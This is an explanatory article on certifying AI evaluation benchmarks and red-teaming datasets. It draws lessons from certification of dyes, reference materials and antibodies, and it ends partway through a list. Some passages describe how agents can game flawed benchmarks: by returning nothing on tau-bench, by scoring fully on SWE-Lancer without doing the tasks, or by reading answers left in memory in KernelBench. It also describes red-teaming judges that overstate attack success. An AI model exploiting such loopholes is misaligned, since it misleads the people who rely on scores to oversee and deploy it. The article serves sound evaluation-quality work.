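# Independent certification of AI evaluation benchmarks and red-teaming datasets

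## What benchmarks, harnesses and red-teaming datasets are, and what certifying one means

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models rely largely on tests to learn what a model can do and whether it behaves safely. The best-known kind of test is the benchmark, a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. An item is one question or task, with everything needed to score it. A red-teaming dataset is a collection of adversarial or harmful requests that testers use to see whether a model's safeguards hold. An evaluation harness is the software that feeds items to a model, records its output and computes the score.

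Certifying one of these tests would mean that an outside body examines the test itself, rather than the models that take it, and states in writing that the test meets a published standard. Benchmarks ordinarily gain authority through use instead. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024), an assessment of 24 benchmarks, defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that researchers have adopted as a common basis for comparing methods. That definition does not require anyone to have checked the items, and in 2026 audits of some of the most trusted benchmarks found a large share of their items defective.

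### One coding item from start to finish

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair software. Its items come from 12 open-source Python projects, and each item pairs a problem that a user reported on the code-sharing site GitHub with the code change that resolved it. In August 2024 OpenAI released a hand-checked selection of 500 items called SWE-bench Verified, and developers began quoting their scores on it when releasing new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites one of the 500, pylint-4551, as an example of a flawed item.

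The prompt is a user's complaint about Pylint, a program that checks Python code and includes a tool for drawing diagrams of a program's structure. The user reports that the tool ignores type hints (notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds), gives a three-line example and asks to see "a : String" in the diagram. The model receives this text and the project's code as it stood before the repair, but not the tests used to score its work. Errors can enter at this stage, because a prompt may omit something the tests check for or point the model towards the wrong behaviour.

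A language model can only produce text, so to work on a code base it needs an agent scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control loop around the model. (Some sources call this the agent harness, which is easily confused with the evaluation harness.) A poor scaffold can hold back a capable model. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer Anthropic, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. An Anthropic researcher then found that the scoring rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others involved chance, so nobody could reproduce them exactly. After Anthropic fixed the bugs and used a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Because Anthropic made both changes before reporting the new score, the case does not show how much of the gain came from the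 scaffold.

For pylint-4551, the model returns a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. The evaluation harness applies the patch to a copy of the project inside a container, a sealed software environment meant to behave the same on every machine. It then runs the tests, writes logs and marks the item resolved or unresolved. Containers sometimes fail to start, and runs time out. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, likely infrastructure failures stay in the total, so a machine fault can lower a model's score just as a wrong answer does. The harness also stores results under the name of the run, so anyone who submits a new patch under an old name gets the old result back.

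The hidden check includes tests that failed before the human repair and must now pass, and tests that passed before and must still pass. The model gets credit only if all of them pass. For pylint-4551, the test file begins by importing `get_annotation`, a function that the programmer created in the original repair but that does not appear in the user's complaint. A model can therefore repair the fault correctly, choose another name, and fail with an import error. This makes pylint-4551 a defective item, because its score does not reflect whether the model did what the prompt asked. Wrong answer keys, ambiguous prompts and broken environments also produce defective items.

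Checks can also require too much or too little. In another item, sympy-18199, the prompt describes only one of the three separate issues that the original code change fixed, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found the opposite fault in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor benchmark, where some tests covered so little that incomplete fixes could pass.

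Finally, the harness adds up the results. Each of the 500 items is worth 0.2 percentage points. A model may solve an item on one run and fail it on the next, so the total depends on how the tester counts repeated attempts, and a score is hard to interpret without that counting rule. For example, a model that succeeds three times in four has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three.

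Contamination occurs when test items or answers reach a model through its training data or during the test. SWE-bench draws on public code, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 could produce the exact human-written fix for one item from a short snippet of the item's description. Contamination and defective items make each other worse. The tests for the item django-14725 require a parameter that the prompt does not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled that parameter from the project's release notes while working on the item. A model without that memory would probably have failed, however good it was at repairing software. One defence against contamination is sequestered testing, in which a model runs on test data that its developer never sees.

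### A red-teaming prompt and its judge

A red-teaming item starts with a harmful request. The tester sends it as it stands, or rewords or disguises it to get past the safeguards, and the system replies. A judge, which may be a program, a model or a person, then decides whether the reply counts as a violation. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that the judge counts as having produced the forbidden behaviour. For n attempts it is

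ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(Rᵢ, Pᵢ)

where Pᵢ is a request, Rᵢ the system's reply, and J equals 1 if the judge finds a violation and 0 if it does not. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate J from a second function, s, which stands for the correct ruling under a precise definition of the forbidden behaviour. Testers want to know the average of s. They can only compute the average of J.

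The requests may be a poor sample of the ones that matter, and settings such as the system prompt can change the reply. On present evidence, the judge is the weakest point. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels on 6,442 samples from adversarial tests. It reports that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average, and that standard ones considerably overstated how often attacks succeed. Because the judge scores every item in the dataset, a bad one does more damage than a bad hidden test in SWE-bench, which spoils a single item.

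### Who does the checking, and what they can issue

Other industries have long had standard terms for this. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, sorts checks by who performs them. The provider of an item carries out first-party checks, and a purchaser or anyone else with an interest in using it carries out second-party checks. Third-party checks come from someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the item. The standard lists data among the things people can check, so its terms apply directly to benchmarks.

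By these definitions, neither of OpenAI's two audits was a third-party check. Its audit of SWE-bench Verified was first-party because OpenAI made that benchmark. Using outside engineers does not change this as long as they work on the maker's behalf and under its control. Its audit of SWE-Bench Pro was second-party because OpenAI did not make that benchmark but had reported its own models' scores on it. By the same reasoning, any other AI developer that uses SWE-Bench Pro could not carry out a third-party audit of it.

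In the AI field, an audit usually means a one-time examination and a report of its findings. ISO/IEC uses the term more strictly and expects the auditor to set the requirements beforehand. Certification goes further, with a third party stating in writing that a specified product or batch meets a published standard. A batch is one identified version of a test, checked and approved as a unit. For SWE-bench Verified, the batch could be the 500 prompts with their test files and containers, and the certificate would no longer cover any copy in which someone had rewritten a test. When a maker issues such a statement about its own product, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration, though it is more commonly known as self-certification.

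Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier or laboratory is competent to do its work, and under ISO/IEC it also covers impartiality and consistency. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose an accreditation programme for people who audit AI companies, along with an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation.

### Certifying a test and certifying a model

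Certifying a benchmark would mean confirming that its items and scoring are sound. It would not show whether any particular model is capable or safe. Certifying a model would mean confirming that it met some requirement, and the certificate's worth would depend on the tests used.

Nearly all of the public debate concerns models and the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues propose frontier audits that would examine a developer's safety claims, systems and practices. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a 2026 article from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, describes proposals for independent organisations that would certify models against specific claims. In September 2026 executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator on their safety practices.

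Press coverage makes it easy to confuse evaluating a model with certifying a benchmark. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) uses "evaluation" for tests of capability, tests of behaviour and assessments of a company's protocols. Checking a benchmark's questions is usually a separate job from evaluating a model, though a reader who hears that outsiders evaluated a model could reasonably assume that somebody had done both. Even a completely honest outside evaluator who runs pylint-4551 will mark correct repairs as failures. Conversely, a high score on a certified benchmark does not certify the model, because the developer may have run the model with unusual settings or trained it on the answers.

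### Self-certification in practice

The maker of a benchmark usually reviews its own items. For SWE-bench Verified, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Scale Labs, which built SWE-Bench Pro, describes a four-stage process in which engineers construct the environments and human experts write the problem statements. According to the summary of *SWE-Bench Pro*, a professional engineer also reviewed every problem, removed ambiguous tests and confirmed that the problem was solvable. Despite these checks, OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken.

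The developer then picks the scaffold, the settings and the number of attempts, runs the benchmark, and publishes the result, often in a "system card" that accompanies the model's release. NPR found that these documents can give little detail on how the company reached its results. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, described the standard practice as one where "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". The think tank interface uses the same image in its *Position Statement*, and notes that EU law already requires outside assessment for syringes and boilers.

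NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications and information agency, observes that internal evaluators have better access to the relevant material and more mature methods. But it concludes that self-assessment is unlikely to suffice, partly because organisations may be more forgiving of themselves. OpenAI's record supports both points. It publicly exposed the faults in its own benchmark, but about eighteen months after publication. It also looked only at problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct work but a poor way to find tests that accept bad work.

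### What rests on the scores

OpenAI says that capability measurements inform its deployment and safety decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties safeguards to a model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a system that reaches "High" capability, and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical". An internal advisory group reviews the safeguards, and the company's leadership decides. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company slowed development in August 2026 because of a security incident and preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be "Critical" in cybersecurity. It paused one kind of training for two weeks and put all work on Astra under its strictest security controls. The announcement does not name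 the tests that produced the evidence.

With thresholds like these, a test that rejects correct answers understates capability and could leave a dangerous model under light safeguards, while a test that accepts bad answers could trigger expensive, unnecessary precautions.

Governments and customers also rely on scores. Reuel and colleagues cite Article 51 of the EU AI Act as a case of benchmarks entering policy. Anthropic reports that Qodo, a code-review company, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because the company's own tests used short, single-attempt tasks and missed the model's gains on longer ones. Qodo then built a new test that gave a clearer picture. Anthropic sells Opus 4.5, so it has an interest in this account, but the explanation is plausible.

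### What a certificate could attest

A certificate for a test could cover five properties:

- Correct items: every answer key is right, every prompt states what the scoring demands, and every check accepts valid answers and rejects invalid ones.
- Construct validity: the test measures the ability or behaviour it claims to measure, so that a coding score reflects skill at repairing software and not luck in guessing a function's name.
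- Reproducible scoring: a second laboratory that runs the same model with the same settings gets the same score, within a stated margin.
- Freedom from contamination: neither the items nor their answers have reached the models that take the test.
- Sound documentation: a user can learn what the test is for, how its makers built it, where its limits lie and which version is in hand.

The 46 criteria that Reuel and colleagues apply touch on most of these, and they found that most of the benchmarks they reviewed did not let others replicate results easily. But many of the criteria concern whether the maker has described or supplied something, and a benchmark with wrong answer keys could meet those. Contamination is a different problem for a certifier because it depends on the model as well as the test. A benchmark that no model had trained on when it was certified may be in the next model's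 training data.

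## How laboratories certify dyes, reference materials and antibodies

Biologists and chemists also depend on materials that they did not make and cannot easily check. A pathologist relies on the dye used to stain a tissue sample, and a laboratory measuring chromium in river sediment relies on the reference sample used to check its instrument. A faulty material can give a wrong result even when the work is careful. Outside bodies check some of these materials, and have checked dyes for more than a century.

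### Dyes

Most cells are nearly transparent under a microscope, so biologists colour them with dyes that bind to some structures more than others. The Biological Stain Commission, a non-profit organisation, tests these dyes. Manufacturers and vendors submit samples voluntarily, according to the Commission's *Our Goals & Mission* page, and the laboratory accepts only powders. Its certificates therefore do not cover ready-made staining solutions.

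The laboratory measures how much of the powder is dye and checks what else it contains. It also stains with the sample, following standard procedures that are good at exposing poor dyes. The Commission publishes some of its limits on its website. For azure B, a blue dye used on blood cells, light absorption must peak between 645 and 649 nanometres, and a ratio taken from the same spectrum must fall between 1.02 and 1.18. In March 2025 the Commission lowered the minimum dye content for azure B from 89% to 80%. It also began to require that azure B make up at least 70% of the closely related dyes in the powder, rather than just a majority. Two certified bottles of azure B may therefore have met different limits, depending on when they were certified.

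Each batch that passes gets its own certificate, which lists the uses it is suitable for. This matters for a product like alcian blue, because the Biological Stain Commission cites a 2022 article that identified at least four distinct dyes sold under that name. Some of them work for everything the original product did, while others are good enough for routine pathology but not for more demanding research on carbohydrates. The Commission says the label on the bottle shows the manufacturer's or vendor's lot number and the Commission's own certification number, and has security features.

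Vendors split batches of dye and resell the parts, and companies sometimes give an old batch a new lot number. The Biological Stain Commission tracks the split batches, and when a lot number changes, it checks that the dye is the same one it certified earlier. Its *Services* page links to a searchable table of every batch certified since 2013.

The Commission funds its work through testing fees and label sales. Only certified batches carry labels, so it earns more from a batch that passes than from one that fails, although the labels would lose their value if users stopped trusting them. Because submission is voluntary, a buyer who finds no label cannot tell whether the dye failed or was never submitted.

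### Certified reference materials

A laboratory can check an instrument by measuring a certified reference material, whose value is already known. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sells its own as Standard Reference Materials, which include oyster tissue, frozen human serum and gas mixtures.

*Metrological Tools for the Reference Materials and Reference Instruments* (Beauchamp, Camara and colleagues, 2020) sets out what NIST must establish before it certifies a value. Staff must know exactly which property the value describes, that the material is uniform down to a stated sample size, and that the value will hold for a stated period. If they doubt any of these, NIST doesn't publish the value. The value must also be accurate, well documented, and traceable through a chain of comparisons to a recognised reference such as the International System of Units. If it fails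 one of these last three requirements, NIST can still publish it as a non-certified value.

Uniformity depends on how much of the material the user takes. Grains rich in one metal may average out in a large sample but distort the result from a small one, so a sediment that works well for chromium tests on 500-milligram samples may be useless for a method that uses 5-milligram samples.

NIST cannot keep re-measuring every constituent of every material, so it uses existing materials as controls when it develops new ones. It has done this with its oyster tissue for 19 years. Five of the control results, four for aluminium and one for cobalt, disagreed with the certified values. NIST's staff attributed the deviations to measurement error because they followed no pattern over time and chemically similar elements did not deviate together. When a certified value does become suspect, NIST stops selling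 the material until new measurements resolve the question. Most materials also carry an expiry date, which NIST can extend. It does not notify customers of extensions, so they have to check for themselves.

The certificate gives the value with an interval around it that contains the true value at a stated level of confidence, typically 95%. NIST may determine the value by one highly reliable method, by two or more independent methods, or by combining its own method with results from outside laboratories. Some properties, such as Rockwell hardness, are defined by the procedure that measures them. Others are estimated from a related quantity, as when chemists estimate protein from total nitrogen. In both cases, NIST must refer the buyer to a public description of the procedure.

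NIST both supplies and certifies these materials, so its certificates are first-party statements under the ISO/IEC definitions. They are useful because NIST has no stake in the readings other laboratories get. The outside check is on the producer. ISO 17034, *General requirements for the competence of reference material producers* (2016), covers competence and consistent operation and requires producers to assess how well a material survives storage and transport, by experiment if necessary. ISO confirmed the standard in 2022 and approved a project to revise it in December 2025. NIST's programme for specialty gases is closer to what a benchmark certifier would do. NIST works with a commercial producer, certifies the gas mixtures under NIST protocols, and links their values to existing NIST standards. The producer may then use a NIST mark.

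### Antibodies

Antibodies are proteins that bind to other molecules, and researchers use them to find a particular protein in cells or tissue. Vendors sell millions of them, and many bind to the wrong protein or to several at once. Proper testing often costs more than the product earns. Ayoubi, Ryan and colleagues estimate in *Scaling of an antibody validation procedure enables quantification of antibody performance* that testing the antibodies for one protein costs about $25,000, while most antibody products bring in less than $5,000 in total sales.

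Their study came out of YCharOS (Antibody Characterization through Open Science), a project that brings together academics, funders and vendors. For each target protein the team chooses a human cell line that makes enough of the protein to detect. It then obtains a "knockout" version of the same line, in which gene editing has disabled the gene for that protein. A good antibody should give a signal in the normal cells and lose it in the knockout cells. The team checks this in three common techniques:

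- Western blot, which separates proteins by size. The target's signal must vanish in the knockout sample, and the antibody must not pick up other proteins.
- Immunoprecipitation, which uses the antibody to pull the protein out of a mixture. It must capture at least 10% of the starting amount.
- Immunofluorescence, which makes the protein glow inside the cell. Normal cells must glow at least 1.5 times as brightly as knockout cells. The team puts both kinds of cell in the same field of view, so that uneven staining or imaging does not bias the comparison.

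Ten companies, which together make about 27% of the world's antibodies, supplied the products and agreed to the protocols. They also chose which products to send, so the sample was not random. The team tested 614 antibodies against 65 proteins, and more than half failed in at least one technique. Of the 578 that vendors had recommended for Western blot, 44% worked cleanly, 35% found the target but also bound other proteins, and 21% failed. Only 39% of the products recommended for immunofluorescence passed. Yet 37% of the antibodies that vendors had not recommended for immunoprecipitation worked for it.

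The vendors' own checks varied in quality. In immunofluorescence, 16 of the 20 products that vendors had tested with genetic controls, such as knockout cells, passed again. Of the products for which vendors had relied on indirect evidence, such as what was already known about the protein, only 38% passed.

Testing antibodies for the same protein side by side also shows whether the test conditions are sound, because if one antibody works, the conditions were suitable and the failures of the others are evidence against those antibodies. When none works, the cause could be either the antibodies or the conditions. *A validated antibody toolbox for ALS research* (Ayoubi, MacDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports YCharOS tests of 303 antibodies for 33 proteins linked to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease. For five proteins, the researchers could not tell whether every antibody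 was poor or the immunofluorescence conditions were wrong, so they left those datasets out of their public reports. Among the antibodies they could assess, 80% detected their target in Western blot, 44% worked in immunoprecipitation and 46% in immunofluorescence. A 2026 YCharOS report, *A guide to selecting high-performing renewable antibodies for KIF5A (Q12840)*, acknowledges that the project does not test every antibody on sale and does not run biological replicates (repeat experiments on independent samples).

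YCharOS is an auditor rather than a certifier. It publishes its data, but according to its *About us* page, "We characterize antibodies; we do not validate or rate them." A separate initiative, Only Good Antibodies, uses the data to help researchers pick products.

Vendors saw the reports before publication. Ayoubi, Ryan and colleagues counted 409 antibodies whose results conflicted with the vendor's recommendations. The companies withdrew 73 of these and changed the recommended uses of another 153. The study reports no change for the remaining 183 (45%). Biddle, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Inadequate antibody validation places substantial numbers of animal and human tissue samples*, followed up the 97 antibodies that had failed every technique tried. They found published papers for 35 of them. Vendors had discontinued 16 of the 35, and 19 were still on sale. Kahn, Virk and colleagues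 (2024), in *Antibody characterization is critical to enhance reproducibility in biomedical research*, point out that an antibody which fails in one assay may work in another, so a failure need not mean withdrawal. This is a good reason to keep a product that failed in one technique, but a weaker reason to keep one that failed in all of them, unless the vendor can show a use for which it works.

Researchers choose antibodies much as AI developers choose benchmarks. Biddle and colleagues surveyed 107 researchers, and 78% rated previous use in their own laboratory as important or very important when choosing an antibody. Of 760 papers that used the failed antibodies, only 120 presented any evidence that the antibody worked. Because those papers go back to 2000, many of the researchers had no independent data to consult.

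### What carries over to AI tests

Some of this is easier with software, because anyone can copy a benchmark without loss, whereas serum can degrade in the post. A user can confirm that a copy matches the certified batch with a checksum (a short code computed from the files). Uniformity still matters because testers sometimes run only part of a benchmark to save money. A small subset may contain far more than its share of defective items, just as a small scoop of sediment may contain too many metal-rich grains.

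The Commission's practice of listing approved uses would apply directly to benchmarks. A certificate for SWE-bench Verified could cover comparing models under one specified scaffold and exclude broader claims about skill in software engineering.

SWE-bench has a partial counterpart to knockout controls. Some of its tests must fail on the unrepaired code, so they can detect a missing repair, but they may still reject a correct one, as in pylint-4551. A certifier could adapt the antibody method by running the tests on several correct solutions by different programmers side by side. If the tests accept one and reject the rest, they are probably at fault.

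Reference materials are a less exact model for benchmarks. Chromium content is a property of the sediment, but a benchmark score is a property of the model that took the test, so a certifier has no such value to assign to the benchmark. It could instead state the share of defective items, with an uncertainty interval. The closest equivalent to a reference material would be a frozen model with an agreed score, which laboratories could run to check their own harnesses. The existing guidance would also need additions. ISO 33405 (ISO, 2024), which supports ISO 17034, does not cover statistical methods for assessing the uniformity and stability of qualitative properties, such as the correctness of an answer key. ISO refers producers of such materials to a companion standard, ISO 33406.

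It is harder to check whether a safety test works than whether a dye does. A technician can look at the stained tissue, and an antibody tester can use knockout cells, but nobody can supply a certifier with a model known to be safe. A tester could remove a model's safeguards and confirm that a red-teaming dataset then produces many violations, but this would only check for the kinds of failure the tester had thought of. The attack success rate, like Rockwell hardness, depends on how it is measured, including the prompts, the settings and the judge. A certifier could attest that a laboratory had followed the procedure, but this would not establish that the result measures safety, much as a correct nitrogen reading does not establish how much protein a sample contains.

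YCharOS can release all its data because publication does not change how an antibody binds. But publishing a benchmark's items makes models more likely to be trained on them, so a certifier has to weigh open checking against how long the test stays useful. NIST can estimate a reference material's expiry date from stability tests, but examining a benchmark would not reveal that a developer had trained a model on it.

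A manufacturer who aims for the Commission's 80% limit on azure B ends up with a purer dye, which is what the buyer wanted. However, an AI developer who trains a model on tasks resembling a certified benchmark may raise the model's score much more than its ability on other work, and certification would make this more tempting because a trusted score is worth more. The certifier would therefore have to keep checking after issuing the certificate whether models that do well on the benchmark also do well on new tasks of the same kind.

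## The published standards an evaluation can be checked against

The Biological Stain Commission can fail a batch of azure B because it has published the limits that azure B must meet. A benchmark certifier would need a similar document. Researchers, governments and standards bodies have written several documents on what makes a good benchmark or how to run one soundly, but most give advice rather than limits.

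### Checklists for the makers of benchmarks

BetterBench, the 2024 assessment of 24 benchmarks, comes closest to having a pass mark. Reuel and colleagues drew its 46 criteria from the research literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, AI developers, benchmark makers and researchers. Two reviewers independently score a benchmark on each criterion, then agree on a result. The benchmark gets 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 if its makers only mention it, and 0 if they ignore it.

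| Stage | Examples of criteria | Average of the 24 benchmarks (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The makers define the ability they test, involve experts and validate any automatic scoring | 10.8 |
| Implementation | The evaluation code works, the data are accessible, and a script reproduces the first published results | 6.2 |
| Documentation | The makers describe how they built the benchmark, its limits and the statistical significance of results | 10.1 |
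| Maintenance | The makers check that the code still runs, name a contact person and accept feedback | 9.6 |

Reuel and colleagues treat an average of 10 as reasonably good. MMLU, a widely quoted test of general knowledge, scored lowest at 5.5, while GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored 11.0. The developers of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini reported their models' results on both without mentioning any difference in quality. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their published results. The BetterBench website lists the benchmarks' scores with explanations and invites corrections.

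An outsider can check almost all of these criteria, because the reviewers used only what the makers had published. To keep the assessment checkable, Reuel and colleagues left out criteria that depend on context or that outsiders would struggle to verify. They put resistance to gaming and clear version numbers on a separate, unscored list. They also left out construct validity, which they say would need experts in each field.

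Reuel and colleagues suggest that regulators could accept only benchmarks above a certain score. This is risky because the score is an average. A benchmark that fully meets ten of the 14 design criteria and ignores the other four averages 10.7 for design, even if its makers have never validated its automatic scoring. Reuel and colleagues accept that makers could meet only the easy criteria, but argue that the result would still be better than a benchmark that met none. That is a fair defence of a checklist but a weak one of a certificate, because buyers would read a certificate as an assurance about the hard criteria too.

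*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses more directly whether a test works. The team included university researchers and staff from Amazon, the industry consortium MLCommons and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers benchmarks like SWE-bench, in which a model uses tools to complete a task over many steps. It has one part on reporting and two on validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark targets. Outcome validity means that the scoring records a success if and only if the agent completed the task.

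τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, fails the first condition. Some of its airline tasks are impossible on purpose, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. An agent that returns nothing at all also passes those tasks. It scored 38% and beat an agent built on GPT-4o.

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. On SWE-Lancer, which tests freelance software work, an agent could score 100% without completing any task. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct answers by 31 percentage points because its checks tried too few kinds of input. Earlier work had also found that KernelBench left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent could read them. For SWE-bench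 Verified, Zhu and colleagues cite research that found that wrong patches passed the tests on 5.2% of tasks, which made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark mainly looked for the opposite error, tests that reject correct work.

Several items on the checklist are tests that an outside certifier could repeat. The certifier can check whether an agent that does nothing scores above zero, whether the reference solution passes, whether the agent can reach the answers in its environment, and whether the environment behaves the same way after it is rebuilt. Other items need judgement, such as whether an answer is "sufficiently complex to prevent guessing". Zhu and colleagues award one point for each item satisfied and set no passing score. A total would mean little anyway, since a benchmark could satisfy every item except the one on hiding the answers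 and still be worthless.

Benchmark makers have started to apply the checklist to their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) presents a test of whether AI agents can improve on published scientific baselines, and goes through the checklist in an appendix. It reports that the tested agent is kept away from the held-out data and that a separate agent computes the scores, and it names the lack of a human baseline as the main gap. This disclosure is useful, but it is self-certification, and a reader would have to verify the descriptions.

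Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, concentrate on construct validity. Their 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences, and the team then made eight recommendations:

- Define the ability or behaviour that the benchmark measures.
- Measure that and nothing else.
- Choose items that represent the whole range of relevant tasks.
- Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
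- Prepare for contamination.
- Use statistical methods to compare models.
- Analyse the errors that models make.
- Justify the claim to construct validity.

Each recommendation comes with a short checklist. The third gives the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from them would not predict how well a model performs with larger numbers. Twenty-seven percent of the benchmarks included items chosen because they were convenient to obtain. About 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

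These questions are harder for an outsider to apply than they look. Bean and colleagues had a random sample of 46 papers reviewed twice, and agreement between reviewers was 0.524 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For a yes/no question, this corresponds to giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The reviewers were specialists with a shared codebook, so certifiers using the same questions would probably reach different verdicts fairly often.

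Part of construct validity can be measured. Scores on a coding benchmark should rise and fall with scores on other coding benchmarks (convergent validity) and less closely with scores on unrelated tests, such as history quizzes (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 benchmarks. The second check is harder to interpret because stronger models tend to be better at most things.

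### Guidance for the people who run the tests

Governments have mostly written guidance for evaluators, who choose an existing benchmark and run it. The main US document is NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance that the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation wrote after working with leading American AI organisations. (The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.) NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments from 30 January to 31 March 2026. The agency does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

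The NIST draft has nine practices in three groups, covering how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft urges evaluators to document what each benchmark measures, quantify uncertainty and avoid claims beyond the benchmark's scope. The draft also warns that giving a model internet access during a test can cause contamination. A separate NIST document, AI 800-3, covers statistical models for evaluation results.

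An outside reader could check whether an evaluator's report contains a confidence interval or names the model version, but the NIST AI 800-2 draft mainly concerns the evaluator's conduct. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives evidence that a bad answer key can still distort results. Its researchers measured how well agents could predict their own failures on τ-bench. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Self-prediction scores improved for almost every agent when the researchers used only a verified subset of tasks. They asked NIST to warn evaluators about this problem.

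In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, its guidance for third-party evaluators. The network, which grew out of a group of national AI safety institutes and has since changed its name, has ten members, including the EU, the UK, the US, Japan and Kenya. The guidance has no legal force. It is based largely on the NIST draft, and NIST says that the preliminary consensus from a meeting of members in December 2025 already reflected the American work. The advice on construct validity follows the checklists of Bean and colleagues almost word for word, so academic recommendations have passed into intergovernmental guidance within a year.

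Some of the Network's advice is specific enough to check. Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to improve a model's performance, and the Network tells them to do this on items that are not used for the final score. It suggests using 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final evaluation. An outsider with the logs could see whether an evaluator had kept the two sets separate. Holding out items for tuning makes the final score less precise. With this split, only 100 to 150 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified would remain for the final evaluation. For a model that solves about 70% of such items, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points on 100 items, compared with 4 on the full set. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a very large benchmark would need a smaller share for tuning.

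The guidance covers only automated evaluations, mostly of capability. It does not explain how to build a test or interpret the results. It also excludes red-teaming and tests of agents, although the Network says many of its practices apply to agent tests and refers readers to Zhu and colleagues and to the NIST draft. So a certifier could not use it to assess how the makers of SWE-bench wrote their hidden tests, or whether a red-teaming dataset has a sound judge.

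The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI is responsible for ISO/IEC 42119, a series of voluntary standards on testing AI. Part 2 (2025) applies existing software-testing standards to AI systems. The committee's programme also includes parts on verification and validation, red teaming, and the quality of systems that generate text. These documents concern the testing of AI systems, so a laboratory might follow the right process with a defective benchmark. In the US, NIST (2025) describes a project to write "zero drafts", thorough first versions of standards that it will submit to the private-sector bodies that develop voluntary ones, including a draft on AI testing.

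### What EU law adds

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Its second paragraph requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology and benchmarking authorities. This gives the Commission a legal basis for supporting a certification scheme, but it does not oblige anyone to use a particular benchmark or have one certified.

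The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closer to imposing requirements on evaluations. Developers sign it voluntarily and can then use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Appendix 3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, internal validity and external validity. A result is internally valid if it reflects the model rather than a flaw in the test, and externally valid if it carries over to real conditions.

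A benchmark full of items like pylint-4551 would undermine an evaluation's internal validity, so a certificate for the benchmark could serve as evidence under the Code. But the obligation falls on the developer that runs the evaluation, so the maker of a public benchmark has no duty to seek a certificate. The developer could also offer other evidence instead.

### Turning advice into a pass or fail

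ISO's drafting rules reserve "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The Network's guidance consists almost entirely of recommendations. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) makes a similar point about the American draft, arguing that NIST does not address the use of results for certification. The group promotes credentials for AI agents and so has an interest in the matter, but it reasonably says that certification needs defined pass/fail thresholds, a record of who has handled the evidence, and independent evaluators.

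The Network advises evaluators to "assess the quality of the benchmark". It mentions the variety of the items, their number and the risk of contamination, and suggests elsewhere that evaluators inspect items by hand where possible. An evaluator who looked at five items and one who looked at 500 could both claim to have followed this. A certifiable version for correct items might read as follows:

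- Batch: the 500 prompts, test files and containers of SWE-bench Verified, identified by a checksum.
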